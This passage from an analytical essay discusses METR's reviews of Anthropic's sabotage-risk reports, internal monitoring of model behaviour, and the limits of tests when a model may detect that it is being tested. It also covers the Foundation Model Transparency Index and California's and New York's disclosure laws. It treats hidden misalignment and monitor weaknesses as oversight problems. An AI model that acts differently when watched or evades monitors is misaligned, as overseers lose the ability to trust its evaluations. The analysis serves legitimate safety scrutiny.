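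They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They also had two complaints, which have different remedies.

The first concerned monitoring. Anthropic uses automated systems to check records of what its models do inside the company and flag anything suspicious. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these convinced the reviewers that the monitoring was weaker than a reader of the public version would think. This is a problem of secrecy, which Anthropic could fix by publishing the examples so that anyone could judge the monitoring. It may have had a good reason not to, since describing what the monitors miss would help people evade them. In that case,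 it could show the examples to more reviewers than these three.

The second complaint was that the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. They had already read the whole report, so publishing it wouldn't have resolved this complaint.

The way Anthropic built its argument helps explain their doubt. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that its models had no hidden, widespread misalignment. It considered that its experience with earlier models and the results of its tests made such misalignment "unlikely", and that its experiments in deliberately training models badly and the way it had trained these particular models made it only "somewhat unlikely". Yet its overall verdict was "very unlikely".

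Combining weaker evidence in this way is sound in principle. If three tests would each miss a badly misaligned model a quarter of the time, and they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only about 1.6 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). But if they fail for the same reason, such as the model's ability to detect tests, they will all miss it together, and the chance of missing it stays at 25 percent however many tests there are. Anthropic listed among the report's limitations that its models might detect tests more often than the company believed.

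Nobody can yet read a model's aims from its weights, so evaluators have to consider whether it is behaving well only because it is being tested. This part of the problem comes from intrinsic opacity. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that the company's tests might not detect misaligned reasoning, and in March 2026 METR again doubted that the tests were sensitive enough, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers had an unredacted report in both cases, but seeing the redacted passages did not remove the doubt.

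Still, the nature of neural networks doesn't explain all of the second complaint. A company can also run too few tests, or argue badly from the ones it has run. In May 2026 METR found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about models that automate research. METR later reviewed planned changes to that report, so at least some of the problem was something a company can work on by itself.

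Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026) of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic also provided them with company hardware and a place to work, and it gave up any veto over their risk analysis, though it could still remove confidential facts.

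METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the assessment, as METR once had to trust Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

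METR saw the evidence in full and reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure about it too. How much faster a company works with AI depends on people and projects as well as models, and would be hard to determine even if somebody had explained every weight, so this uncertainty shouldn't be treated as another case of intrinsic opacity.

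### The transparency index and the state laws

The best-known measure of openness among AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. They give a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as where it got its training data and how much computation it used. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed much of what they check for. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

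The index measures how much companies keep secret and, to some extent, what they haven't examined, since a company has to know something before it can publish it. It doesn't measure how well they understand their models. IBM's score of 95 means that an outsider has much less to guess about before starting to investigate, not that IBM's engineers can explain how their model writes a sentence any better than xAI's can explain theirs.

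California has passed two laws of this kind, both in force since January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise the results of their risk assessment and say how far they involved outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

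SB 53 deals mostly with secrecy, but a company can't summarise a risk assessment it never made, so the law also pushes companies to assess risks. It doesn't require the assessment to be conclusive. Anthropic could comply with a report that METR considers far from adequate, as long as the company followed its own plan and was truthful. Companies may also leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if they describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have withheld its examples about monitoring, but readers would have had some notice that they existed.

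New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, except that companies have only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed this ban, among other provisions. The ban could have kept a dangerous model off the market, though it wouldn't have made any model easier to understand.
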